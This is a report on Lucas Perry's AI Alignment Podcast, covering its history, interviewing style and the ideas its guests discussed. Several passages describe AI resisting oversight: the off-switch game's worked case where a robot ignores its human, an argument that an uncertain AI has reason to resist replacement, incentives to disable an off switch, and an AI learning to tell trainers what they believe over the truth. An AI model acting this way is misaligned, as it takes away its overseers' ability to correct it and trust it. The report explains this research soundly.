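# The influence of Lucas Perry's AI Alignment Podcast, 2018 to 2022

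## What was the AI Alignment Podcast, and who made it?

The AI Alignment Podcast was a series of long interviews about how to make artificial intelligence do what people want. Lucas Perry started it in April 2018 at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The guests were machine learning researchers, philosophers and policy specialists. FLI dropped the series' name during 2020, but Perry kept interviewing people about alignment on FLI's general podcast until 2022.

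AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend or value. FLI often called it value alignment. Boston University's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, a biography of the computer scientist who became the series' first guest, describes the aim as getting AI systems to act on the goals and values "of their users and of society at large". These two aims can conflict, since a user may want something that harms everyone else.

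An AI system can cause harm by following an ordinary instruction too literally. Ariel Conn, who then hosted the general podcast of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), gave an example in the institute's *AI and the Value Alignment Problem with Meia Chita-Tegmark and Lucas Perry* (2018). A passenger who tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible means as fast as the law and everyone's safety allow. A human driver would understand this without being told, but a machine built only to maximise speed would not. FLI worried most about a far more powerful system making the same mistake. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, pursued the wrong goal, people might be unable to stop it. People in the field call this an existential risk, meaning a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

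Five people founded FLI in March 2014: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The institute funds research, holds conferences and lobbies governments on AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Elon Musk gave the first $10 million for its research grants in 2015. The podcast therefore came out of an advocacy organisation whose founders already thought that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that research could reduce the danger.

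Before the podcast launched, Perry already had ties to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to find and do what helps others most. Kumar (2019) reported in *FLI December, 2018 Newsletter* that Perry took part in an outreach forum with the Centre for Effective Altruism in February 2018, and that in April he helped run a workshop on skills for reducing existential risk at the movement's Boston conference. Many people in the movement rank existential risks among the most pressing problems. Their main discussion site is the EA Forum. LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, is linked to the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers post their work.

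### Perry's work before the series

Perry studied philosophy at Boston College and then worked at FLI as a project coordinator, according to *Lucas Perry*, a speaker's biography from Long Now Boston. In that job, Perry helped organise Beneficial AI 2017, the conference at Asilomar in California that produced FLI's principles for AI development, and worked on grants for AI safety research. Perry also campaigned for nuclear divestment, which means persuading people and institutions to take their money out of companies that make nuclear weapons.

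The idea behind the podcast is clearest in a workshop that FLI held with the Berggruen Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research in Long Beach, California, in December 2017. The programme included the question of who should have the right to decide when values conflict (Future of Life Institute, 2017). The speakers included the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and the writer Sam Harris, who each gave a short talk. Perry and Chita-Tegmark described the workshop on 28 February 2018 as Conn's guests on FLI's general podcast. Perry complained that people had treated value alignment as a purely technical matter for AI safety researchers, and the workshop was meant to bring in everyone else.

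By Perry's own account, it settled very little. The participants could not agree even on the minimum conditions for deploying AGI safely. Chita-Tegmark remembered a roboticist who more or less begged the ethicists to tell him what to implement, while the ethicists wanted the engineers to explain which ethical problems they thought they had.

In the same conversation Perry defined value alignment as bringing an AI's goals, actions and decisions "in accordance with what humans deem to be the good", and divided the problem into three:

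- the technical work of building systems that reliably do what people want;
- the ethical question of what is worth wanting;
- governance, meaning the laws, policies and international coordination under which the other work happens.

Perry included governance because companies or countries that race to build AGI first have a reason to cut safety work in favour of making their systems more powerful, however good the available safety techniques are.

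This is a very broad definition, and Chita-Tegmark immediately pointed out a narrower one, on which alignment means getting a system to adopt your own values and goals. On the narrow definition, ethics and governance are related but separate problems, and an engineer can make progress without them. Chita-Tegmark doubted that the narrow version would be enough, because people often fail to act on their values and may not have clear access to their own preferences, which makes them poor examples for a system to learn from.

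Perry's reason for the broad reading was more philosophical. When Conn asked whether value alignment could ever be finished, Perry thought that nothing in physics or computer science rules out solving the technical and governance parts, but that the ethical part depends on metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks whether moral claims can be true. In his view, if there are moral facts, alignment has a fixed target and could in principle be completed. If there are none, it continues for as long as people's values keep changing. Someone with this view has an obvious reason to invite moral philosophers onto a podcast about AI.

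With FLI colleagues Jessica Cussins and Richard Mallah, Perry had also mapped the alignment problem as a large tree, with one main branch each for technical work, ethics and governance. The map, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Value Alignment Research Landscape*, is an interactive page on which each node is a concept. Hovering over a node shows a definition, clicking on it opens a longer discussion, and orange lines link related ideas. A narrower map, FLI's *FLI AI Safety Research Landscape*, covers only technical research. Perry hoped the wider map would help specialists understand each other's fields, since few ethicists know how a machine might infer a person's goals from behaviour and few engineers spend their time on metaethics.

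### The launch and the format

The series began about five weeks after that conversation. Its first episode was the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018), an interview with a doctoral student at Berkeley about machines that learn what people want. According to the introduction, the series would feature "technical and non-technical researchers" from machine learning, AI safety, governance, coordination, ethics, philosophy and psychology because of the "fundamentally interdisciplinary nature of AI alignment". This approach to choosing guests followed the argument of the Long Beach workshop. The introduction also directed listeners to the map, which it described as preliminary. Perry told them at the start that the meaning of "value-aligned" was an open question that the series would discuss.

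That first page also set the format, with a short introduction followed by a list of seven topics (from inverse reinforcement learning to the aggregation of many people's preferences), links to four of the guest's papers, and a full transcript. The interview has one guest and runs for an hour and 25 minutes, according to the podcast directory entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (Metacast, 2018). Some later episodes had two guests.

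The Future of Life Institute's web page for the launch episode is dated 4 April 2018, but its podcast feed gives 25 April. Metacast's directory also gives 25 April, though this is weak confirmation because directories usually copy their dates from the feed. The web page may have gone up before the audio reached the podcast apps, but the three-week difference doesn't affect the rest of this report.

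Kumar (2018), in *FLI June, 2018 Newsletter*, told readers to expect a new episode on the 15th of each month, or the first Monday after. Perry roughly kept to this schedule at first, releasing episodes on 14 June, 16 July, 16 August and 18 September. Conn's show came out at the end of the month and covered all of FLI's concerns, from autonomous weapons to climate change. The two podcasts shared channels, so a subscriber to one got both.

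Ian Rusconi, who edited and produced the Future of Life Institute's podcasts, explained that work in the institute's *Existential Hope in 2020 and Beyond with the FLI Team* (2019). The guests did not record in a studio, so Rusconi first had to clean up noise and echo. Taking out pauses, breaths and filler words could then shrink a recording to as little as half its length, before Rusconi began to cut digressions. Rusconi also described the host's "tightrope act" of serving both a popular audience and specialists by going into technical detail but stopping to clarify jargon. Rusconi was praising colleagues, but the description does show the standard they were working to.

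### Two podcasts with one host

In the autumn of 2019 Conn left the role and Perry took over the general show as well. Kumar (2019) announced the change in *FLI October, 2019 Newsletter* and thanked Conn for several years of hosting. For a while Perry kept separate titles for the two shows. The catalogue of his work in the Future of Life Institute's *Our content* lists an interview on machine ethics under "AI Alignment Podcast" on 15 November and one on the psychology of existential risk under "FLI Podcast" on 2 December, and the titles continue to alternate into January 2020.

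In the year-end episode of December 2019, Perry, by then FLI's project manager, explained how the AI Alignment Podcast differed from the FLI Podcast. The AI Alignment Podcast was meant to promote and broaden discussion of alignment among "both technical experts and persons interested in the issue", including people from any discipline that could inform the problem. The FLI Podcast was more general, and Perry wanted it to cover technological and existential risk and the wisdom people need to manage powerful technologies. Perry counted both podcasts as advocacy, one of three parts of the job. The other two were support for research and direct project work.

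The separate name then went out of use over several months in 2020. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists the series in *Our content*, where the last title beginning with "AI Alignment Podcast" is from 16 April. From 15 June, the titles give only the guests and the subject. FLI still filed five more interviews under the series, which ended with the researcher Andrew Critch's episode on 16 September. FLI's show notes for that episode introduce it as part of the AI Alignment Podcast.

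The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counts 29 episodes on its podcast page, from 2018 to 2020. The count is probably one short, because FLI's list for the series omits an interview with Jade Leung on the governance of AI from 22 July 2019. The catalogue of Perry's work includes the series' name in that interview's title.

Perry described the podcast's purpose again in January 2021, with a different emphasis, in the Future of Life Institute's *Max Tegmark and the FLI Team on 2020 and Existential Risk Reduction* (2021). Perry had come to think that neither the public nor governments understood existential risks even in simple terms, and so did not take them seriously enough. Perry therefore thought outreach had to include both a broad audience and the officials who can shape laws and institutions. Well-known guests such as the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Steven Pinker were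 a way to do that, since they attracted listeners who would not have come for a specialist.

In 2018 the aim was to get the disciplines talking to one another. By 2021 it was closer to public education. Some of the difference may come from Perry now describing two podcasts at once, one of which had always been meant for general listeners. Perry based the premise about public ignorance on personal experience and cited no survey. Still, the two aims usually require different conversations, because one that helps a machine learning researcher understand metaethics is seldom the one a legislator needs.

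### The end of Perry's time as host

The FLI Podcast continued to cover alignment after the series ended. In November 2021 it ran an interview with Rohin Shah of the AI company DeepMind, who had appeared several times on the AI Alignment Podcast. The Future of Life Institute described the interview as being about value alignment and how a researcher might decide whether to work on safety.

Perry announced that he was leaving as host before the conversation in the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), an interview of 4 March 2022 with two founders of the AI company Anthropic. He said that FLI was hiring a successor and announced plans for a new podcast on wisdom, philosophy, science and technology, in which existential risk and alignment would still come up. He had already announced his departure in the previous two episodes, which were probably those of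 26 January and 9 February, judging by the dates in the Future of Life Institute's *Our content*.

Gus Docker succeeded Perry and spoke as "the new host" in the Future of Life Institute's *Philip Reiner on Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2022), published on 6 October. He still hosts the show, which the institute now releases weekly.

The years 2018 to 2022 cover both the AI Alignment Podcast and the alignment interviews that Perry later recorded for the FLI Podcast. A search for only the old name will miss the later interviews, including the one with Anthropic's founders.

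## How did it explain research to newcomers, compared with 80,000 Hours and AXRP?

Perry explained research mainly by stopping guests to ask what a word meant, then restating the answer in simpler terms. This worked better for single terms than for the ideas behind them, which Perry often treated as known or approached through philosophy. AXRP, a podcast that Daniel Filan started in December 2020, went through researchers' papers in far more technical detail. The 80,000 Hours Podcast was probably the easiest of the three for a beginner, at least on moral uncertainty, which it covered with a guest Perry also interviewed.

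### The first episode

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first guest, worked on inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the goal as a score and the system learns behaviour that earns a high one. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's behaviour and infers the score, which represents what they want.

Perry asked for a definition near the start, which is what a newcomer needed, but offered his own before the guest could answer. In the Future of Life Institute's transcript, he suggested that safety researchers see the method as "an empirical means of conquering descriptive ethics", meaning a way to describe clearly what someone values at a given time. Hadfield-Menell accepted this as one description, but he thought of the method as a way of modelling behaviour that assumes the person is pursuing a goal. That assumption affects what the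 model predicts when the person is somewhere new.

Perry then moved on to the guest's research, so a beginner had heard two abstract definitions and no example. A plain explanation came only near the end of the interview, when Hadfield-Menell said the job is to "just figure out what someone wants".

Perry did better with individual terms. When Hadfield-Menell mentioned Goodhart's law, Perry asked him to explain it, and he said that a metric stops being a good metric once it becomes an objective. Perry gave the example that optimising for test scores doesn't end up optimising for the intelligence they were meant to measure. Hadfield-Menell agreed, and said that any goal a programmer writes down will only be correlated with what people really want, which is a serious problem if the system pursuing it is very powerful.

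Perry also asked about Clippy, the cartoon paperclip in Microsoft Word that kept offering to help with letters. Hadfield-Menell used it as an example of a system that is too deferential. It always went away when told to, but it asked so often that it became a joke. They didn't explain some other terms, including wireheading (triggering a reward directly instead of doing what the reward was for) and moral epistemology (the study of how anyone could know moral facts). Hadfield-Menell also had to ask Perry about the word "agential".

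The best teaching in the episode came from the guest, Hadfield-Menell, who asked Perry to imagine a chess assistant whose suggestions are bad 90% of the time. Perry said he wouldn't call it value-aligned. Hadfield-Menell then explained that the program has exactly the right goal and finds any win within ten steps, but usually lacks the computing power to look far enough ahead. He said people who hear about the search first almost always call the program aligned but stupid. A listener could follow this example without mathematics and see why "aligned" is hard to define.

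### The off-switch result

The hardest result in the episode concerns whether an AI system would let a person turn it off. A system with a fixed goal has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a person and a robot. FLI helped fund the work.

The robot in the game tries to get the best outcome for the person but is uncertain what the person wants. It can immediately take the action it has in mind, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

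Suppose the robot assigns a 0.6 probability to the action being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability to it being worth −10. These numbers are illustrative and come from neither the episode nor the paper.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let a perfectly rational person decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

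A rational person presses the switch only when the action is bad, so the robot keeps all of the possible gain and avoids all of the possible loss by letting the person decide. It should therefore leave the switch alone, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e*, and a bad one with probability *e*, so letting the person decide is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 6 − 10*e*. When *e* is more than 0.4, this is less than 2, the value of acting at once, so the robot does better by ignoring the person.

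Whether the robot should ask depends as much on its own confidence as on the person's error rate, *e*. If the robot becomes 95% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9 and asking is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so an error rate above 5% makes asking worse. With these payoffs, the robot should ask only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model, in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. They illustrated the problem with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. They also found that a robot is less useful when it is less sure than it ought to be.

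The audio gave listeners the conclusions but little of the reasoning. Hadfield-Menell explained that the robot must think it might be wrong, that it will then always defer to a perfectly rational person, and that a small amount of irrationality breaks this guarantee. He added that we should expect a system that keeps learning about someone to lose its reason to defer over time. But he didn't describe the robot's three choices, give any payoffs or explain why the robot learns something from the person's decision. The result depends on that last step. Perry didn't ask about it, so a listener who wanted it had to open the paper, which FLI linked from the episode page.

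The spoken version also made the role of uncertainty sound simpler than it is. Hadfield-Menell called uncertainty a necessary condition, but in the paper even a robot that is certain has no reason to disable the switch if the person is perfectly rational, because asking never leads to a worse outcome. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) separates the cases of full and limited rationality. The robot never disables the switch when the person is fully rational, and uncertainty is necessary only when the person's rationality is limited.

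### How AXRP covered the same research

AXRP stands for the AI X-risk (existential risk) Research Podcast. Filan describes it as conversations with researchers about their papers, meant to give a sense of why someone wrote a paper and how it might reduce the risk of AI causing an existential catastrophe. Like Hadfield-Menell, he was a doctoral student under Stuart Russell at Berkeley, so he knew the work firsthand.

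Both hosts interviewed Rohin Shah, another Berkeley researcher, about the same project, Perry in the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018) and Filan about two years later in AXRP's second episode. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people are good at getting what they want, which they often aren't, so Shah tried to have a system learn people's biases along with their goals.

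Perry and Filan both opened their interviews with Shah in ways that would have worked for a beginner. Perry asked Shah to explain his work and set it in the context of the alignment problem. Shah immediately gave a plain definition, then the example of a graduate student who procrastinates and misses a paper deadline. A system that assumed the student was acting perfectly might conclude that graduate students like missing deadlines. On AXRP, Filan began more bluntly by asking, "what's the point of this paper?" He then asked what Shah meant by "bias" and had him summarise the paper in a minute or two.

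The difference is clearest in how the hosts dealt with an impossibility theorem. Shah mentioned to Perry that the theorem rules out learning biases and goals together in general, and Perry stopped him to ask what it meant. Shah answered with a clear example. If he picks an apple over an orange, he may like apples and be good at getting them, or he may like oranges and be so biased that he always picks the opposite of what he wants. His behaviour looks the same either way. Perry said this made sense and returned to the main thread. Filan already knew the problem and raised it himself as an objection, asking whether the project was "literally impossible".

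That question led to the part of the research that Perry's listeners mostly didn't hear about. Shah told Filan about two ways around the theorem. One is to assume that people are close to rational, so the system starts with a model of perfect planning and adjusts it to fit their behavior. The other is to give the system the true goals for half of the tasks, so it can learn people's biases from those and apply them to the rest. He tested both on simulated people who collected rewards on small grids and had biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness. Without either assumption, pursuing the goals that the system inferred earned about no reward on average. With either one, the system did a little better than one that assumed people were rational. Shah was surprised that knowing half of the goals helped only slightly more than assuming near-rationality.

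Perry's listeners heard only that the method worked somewhat better "in simplified settings" and that Shah was, on balance, rather pessimistic about it.

Filan also asked why Shah had put the assumption of near-rationality into the system's starting point, where its influence depends on details such as how long the training lasts. He suggested a more direct method, and Shah agreed that it seemed better. Filan pointed out that many human biases are mistaken beliefs about the world, whereas Shah's model treated them as errors in planning. He then argued at length that researchers should aim for an AI that does a definite task, such as planning a city, before one that improves someone's life in general. Shah disagreed, but while answering he said that he wouldn't bet on the paper mattering for alignment at all. This was an unusually frank admission from a guest about his own work, and Filan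 got it by repeatedly asking what the paper was for.

The AXRP episode was harder for newcomers to follow. Filan and Shah discussed gradient descent, convolutional layers and Boltzmann distributions with little or no explanation. When Filan asked Shah to define one kind of neural network for the audience, listeners had to know what a "tabular Markov Decision Process" is to understand the answer. Perry's episode had almost no unexplained jargon. It also covered much more of the field, including Shah's reasons for giving up the idea that an AI should infer one correct set of human values and pursue it forever. Someone who wanted to know what alignment researchers disagreed about in 2018 would have learned more from Perry.

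Filan was not always the harder host to follow. When Hadfield-Menell appeared on AXRP, Filan asked the obvious beginner's question about the off-switch game, which is why the person can't just turn the robot off. Hadfield-Menell set out the three choices and explained that a person is more likely to press the switch when the action is bad, so the robot can learn from being switched off. This step is missing from the 2018 audio.

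Filan then worried that a robot that calculates whether to defer might be wrong about what people want and do something irreversible. Hadfield-Menell replied that calculation works when the designers have identified everything that matters to the decision, as they perhaps have for a self-driving car. If they have left something out, the robot can become confidently wrong, and plain obedience is safer. He had told Perry much the same in 2018, though not in response to an objection.

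Filan's questions also exposed some confusion. In 2018 Hadfield-Menell had advised designers to underestimate, if anything, how rational people are, and Perry didn't question this. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell couldn't remember which mistake was safer, and after Filan reasoned aloud he leaned towards the opposite advice. They didn't resolve the question, and Filan joked that listeners now had a reason to read the paper. Filan also asked where listeners could find the critics' side, and Hadfield-Menell recommended a long blog post by the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

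### 80,000 Hours and career advice

At the end of the first episode, Perry asked how a listener could get into this kind of research. Hadfield-Menell recommended a guide by the researcher Jan Leike, published by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people do more good through their careers. 80,000 Hours says its own podcast covers urgent global problems and "how you can use your career to solve them". The show invites guests from many professions to weigh the case for and against working on different issues. Alignment was one of many such issues, though the show now describes its subject as artificial intelligence.

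William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism and 80,000 Hours, discussed moral uncertainty on both Perry's podcast and the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2018. Moral uncertainty is the problem of how to act when you don't know which moral theory is right. Robert Wiblin, 80,000 Hours' director of research, hosted the earlier interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018).

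80,000 Hours included career advice throughout its presentation of that interview. Wiblin told listeners at the start that the notes linked to guides on careers in academia, philosophy and effective altruist organisations. The topics included the merits of becoming a philosopher and the downsides of becoming a professor. The podcast listing also offered free one-on-one advice to people who wanted to work on such questions. It makes sense for a show with this purpose to start from decisions its listeners might face, and Wiblin introduced moral uncertainty this way, saying he needed to know how to make decisions himself.

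MacAskill began his explanation with the example of a beer that has a 99% chance of being delicious and a 1% chance of being poisoned. You shouldn't drink it, because dying is far more than a hundred times as bad as the beer is good. He thought people should treat moral theories similarly, by weighing how likely each theory is to be right against how much would be at stake if it were right.

Wiblin suggested that this seemed "kind of easy", and the conversation turned to two difficulties. One is comparing theories. If one theory requires you to kill one person to save five and another forbids it, it isn't clear under which theory the choice matters more. The other is that extreme theories can dominate the calculation. If you think there is a one-in-a-million chance that lying is infinitely wrong, you should never lie, even to save a hundred lives. Wiblin added that a second extreme theory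 might make the same act compulsory, and MacAskill agreed that the sum would then be undefined.

Perry's interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018), came eight months later and skipped all of this. Perry told listeners they could get the basics from Wiblin's interview, linked to it, and went straight to asking which theories of metaethics MacAskill found most credible. MacAskill put about 50% on the view that no moral claim is true. Perry later brought up comparisons between moral theories without explaining why they are difficult, and a listener who hadn't followed the link would have struggled.

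Skipping the basics left time for new material. MacAskill divided alignment into three problems. The first is getting an AI to do what you ask, such as cleaning a room without putting the cat in the bin. The second is getting it to follow the combined preferences of a whole society. The third is working out what people ought to do. He kept this one separate because societies can be badly wrong, and said that a few hundred years ago, what "we" want would have meant what white men wanted.

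Perry objected that even the room-cleaning robot has to learn your preferences, or it won't know to spare the cat, so the first two problems overlap. MacAskill conceded that there was a large grey area. Perry also asked whether the badness of pain might be a fiction produced by evolution, and MacAskill answered that if nothing matters, you lose nothing by acting as though something does. Perry could press an objection as hard as Filan did, but his objections were about philosophy and seldom about the design of an experiment.

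### Criticism of the interviewing

There seems to be little or no published criticism of how Perry interviewed people, and so no reply from him. Listeners may have said more in the comments under transcripts on the EA Forum and LessWrong. The points below are observations from the transcripts of three of about thirty episodes, and no listener is on record as making them.

Length is the weakest complaint about the podcast, since its first episode ran for 85 minutes and 80,000 Hours says its own interviews last more than two and a half hours. 80,000 Hours also produces highlights of 15 to 30 minutes for people who find that length daunting.

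A fairer criticism is that Perry's questions were too long. Before asking MacAskill about alignment, he spoke for more than 400 words, covering two methods of arriving at an ethical view, uncertainty about metaethics, comparisons between theories, and military and economic competition. MacAskill replied that there was a lot to cover and offered his own three-part division instead, and this was much easier to follow.

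Perry's philosophical framing could also confuse the guest. He suggested to Shah that all the animals on Earth might share a "global utility function" driven by thermodynamics and sunlight, and asked how inverse reinforcement learning would apply to it. Shah wasn't sure what Perry was proposing and had to restate the idea before he could respond. He eventually answered that the method works only if you can say what else the thing you are watching could have done, and that it is unclear what the laws of physics could have done instead. Perry's odd question brought out a real limit of the technique, but a beginner had to get through a long exchange about physics, evolution and free choice to reach it.

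## What does the guest list show about the field in those years?

Technical alignment was the most common subject, with 11 of the 24 episodes counted below, but in 2018 Perry gave more episodes to ethics. The best evidence of how ideas changed comes from Rohin Shah, who kept returning to review the field. In 2019 he compared many proposals for aligning future AI. By 2021 he was discussing language models and had become less sure of the usual arguments that AI could cause human extinction. The guest list is a much weaker guide to who worked in the field, because two doctoral students from the same Berkeley centre account for more than half of the technical episodes.

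### Counting the episodes

Most episodes of the series have the prefix AIAP in the Future of Life Institute (FLI) podcast feed. The count below also includes the interview with Jade Leung, an August 2018 episode that lacks the prefix, and the five interviews that FLI filed under the series after dropping the series name from episode titles. Each episode is counted once, under the main subject of its title and topic list, and a two-part interview counts as two episodes.

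| Year | Technical alignment | Ethics and metaethics | Mind and consciousness | Governance | General debate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 2019 (minimum) | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 2020 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 11 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 24 |

Adding the Leung interview, which FLI's own total omits, brings the count to 30. The other six must date from between April and November 2019, so the figures for that year are minimums. Technical alignment would lose its lead only if at least five of the six were about ethics.

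A few episodes could fit in another column. Kaj Sotala's episode about the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale is listed under ethics. Andrew Critch's is listed under technical alignment, although much of it is about competition between the companies and countries that build AI.

The table leaves out the interviews about alignment that Perry recorded for the FLI Podcast after the series ended. They include:

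- Roman Yampolskiy on whether anyone can control advanced AI (March 2021)
- Joscha Bach and Anthony Aguirre, partly on alignment (April 2021)
- Jaan Tallinn, partly on alignment (April 2021)
- Bart Selman on the promises and dangers of AI (May 2021)
- Rohin Shah on the state of the field (November 2021)
- Daniela and Dario Amodei on their company, Anthropic (March 2022)

### The philosophers of 2018

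Every episode from August to October 2018 was about ethics, according to the Future of Life Institute's feed. Brian Tomasik and David Pearce, who came first, both write about reducing suffering but disagree about metaethics. Pearce thinks the badness of agony is an objective fact, while Tomasik doesn't believe in moral facts. William MacAskill followed in September. In October Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher known for his work on animals, talked about becoming a moral realist, someone who believes in moral facts.

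These guests fit Perry's view that alignment has a fixed target only if there are moral facts. Shah's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021* (2021) suggest that the question of moral facts can affect actual research. Perry asked whether an AI might know of a good that people can't grasp, and Shah rejected the premise, saying that "there are only humans, and what humans want to do". He was therefore happy to aim for AI that reasons as people do, only better or faster. He thought someone who believed in moral truths beyond human reach would be less keen on that plan.

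### The 2019 overview

Shah's two-part interview of April 2019 is the series' fullest survey of the field. In the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 1)*, he went through the main organisations and then grouped their work by its goal. He belonged to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and warned that anything he said about other groups would be "somewhat wrong".

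| Approach | Idea | Shah's opinion in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded agency | Work out how an agent can reason about a world that contains it | Showed how little anyone understands intelligence, but had no clear route to safer AI |
| Learning what people want | Infer goals from demonstrations, comparisons or corrections | Somewhat optimistic |
| Iterated amplification and debate | Use AI to help people supervise more capable AI | Promising, but perhaps too expensive |
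| Limits on AI | Prevent catastrophes without having to specify the right goal | Less optimistic, since limits may also block useful work |
| Interpretability | Look inside a system to see how it reaches decisions | Helpful to almost every other approach |
| Comprehensive AI services | Build many narrow systems instead of one general agent | The likeliest path, though general agents would probably follow |

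The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, worked on embedded agency. Several groups, including CHAI, DeepMind and OpenAI, shared the second approach.

Shah was most excited about corrigibility, which he described as an AI trying to help the person in charge of it. A corrigible AI might buy you apples when you wanted oranges, but only because it had misunderstood. He preferred this standard to requiring that the AI always succeed, since nobody can guarantee that a system will never make a mistake.

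Iterated amplification was one plan for building such a system. In the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*, Shah explained it as a cycle that begins with a trusted person. Researchers train a fast AI to imitate the person, though the AI is somewhat less capable. They then give the person many copies of this AI, so the person can split a hard question into parts and delegate them. The group is slower but more capable than the AI alone, and the researchers train a new fast AI to imitate the group. In Shah's made-up scores, ability falls from 5 to 4 in the first round of training, rises to 8 when the person can delegate, and falls only to 7 in the next round of training.

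The plan assumes that each round of training preserves the AI's corrigibility and that people can break any hard problem into small pieces. Nobody had shown either. Shah's test for the second was whether a team could solve the last problem in a differential geometry textbook if each person had ten minutes and none of them already knew the subject. The research organisation Ought was studying how far people could get this way.

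Geoffrey Irving had explained debate to Perry a month earlier. In this method, two AIs argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. It relies on lying being harder than exposing a lie.

Shah had more doubts about impact measures, which penalise an AI for changing the world too much. One version penalises it for becoming less or more able to achieve a wide range of goals. The penalty on gains discourages an AI from seeking money or power or disabling its off switch, all of which would help with almost any goal. Shah objected that many things people want from AI would also change the world a great deal.

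In his fairly simple account of MIRI's case for risk, the most intelligent beings will by default decide what happens, so people will lose control to a much more intelligent AI unless they design it with great care. Shah was more hopeful than many colleagues. He gave less weight to the idea of AI as a single-minded maximiser, and he expected people to take the problem seriously and coordinate. He said he was probably still a pessimist compared with the average person.

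### The 2020 review

Perry brought Shah back a year later with Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI. They worked through Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, a long post on the Alignment Forum, but they started with the case for AI risk and were soon arguing about it.

The argument begins with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, anyone whose choices are consistent acts as if they give every outcome a score, called its utility, and pick the option with the highest expected score. A powerful AI should be consistent, so it should maximise something, and a maximiser has reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

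In the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019* (2020), Shah explained that the theorem doesn't imply that an AI will want power, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser if the function gives its highest score to exactly those twitches. You need further reasons to think that an AI's goals will be of the dangerous kind. Both guests admitted that the simple version of the argument had once convinced them, in Shah's case for half a year.

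Shlegeris accepted this but thought Shah was being unfair to the people who first made the case, because he considered their arguments pretty good overall. Shah replied that the early researchers probably had good reasons for their beliefs, but that what they wrote down was "not very good". He praised one early work, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and called another, *AI Alignment: Why It's Hard and Where to Start*, misleading. Shlegeris then agreed that the written arguments seemed flawed, so they mostly differed over how much credit to give people for reasons they hadn't published.

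People outside the field can judge it only by what has been written. By Shah's account, a reader who found the published case weak in, say, 2015 may have judged it correctly.

They agreed more about ambitious value learning, the attempt to infer a complete set of human values and have an AI pursue them, and both were pessimistic about it. Shlegeris preferred to have an AI predict what people would say about a question and then use the prediction, though he thought this had problems too. For instance, people might not understand a plan for a city well enough to judge it, or might answer differently if someone reworded the question.

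Shlegeris also argued against the idea, central to the first episode, that an AI will accept correction if it is unsure what people want. Suppose its owners want to replace it with a system that infers their values by another method. Judged by the first AI's method, the replacement would pursue the wrong values, so the first AI has a reason to resist. This objection is stronger than any Perry had raised in 2018. Shah agreed that it holds for a perfectly optimal agent in Hadfield-Menell's model, but he wasn't sure how far it applies to real systems.

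### The 2021 interview

By November 2021 Shah worked at DeepMind, and large language models were the biggest change he reported. Perry gave separate segments to these and to foundation models, a broader term for large networks that learn from unlabelled data, such as internet text, before they are adapted to particular tasks. In the Future of Life Institute's interview, Shah explained that researchers had a concrete path to AGI because of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and could now check their abstract arguments against a real kind of system.

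Inner alignment had also become much more prominent. When Perry asked in 2019 what researchers had done about the closely related problem of inner optimisers, Shah said they had clarified that such optimisers could exist. In 2021 inner alignment was the first problem Shah discussed, and he described an experiment that demonstrated it. Researchers wanted to teach an AI to get the coin in a video game, but they trained it on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and still ran skilfully to the right, as it had learned to do in training.

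Shah didn't think this was strong evidence that an AI could acquire any goal at all, because most specialists would probably have predicted the result. He used it to show that good behaviour in training doesn't reveal which goal a system has learned. His other main worry was about feedback. If an AI knows something its trainers don't, and they mark it down for saying so, it learns to say what people believe instead of what is true.

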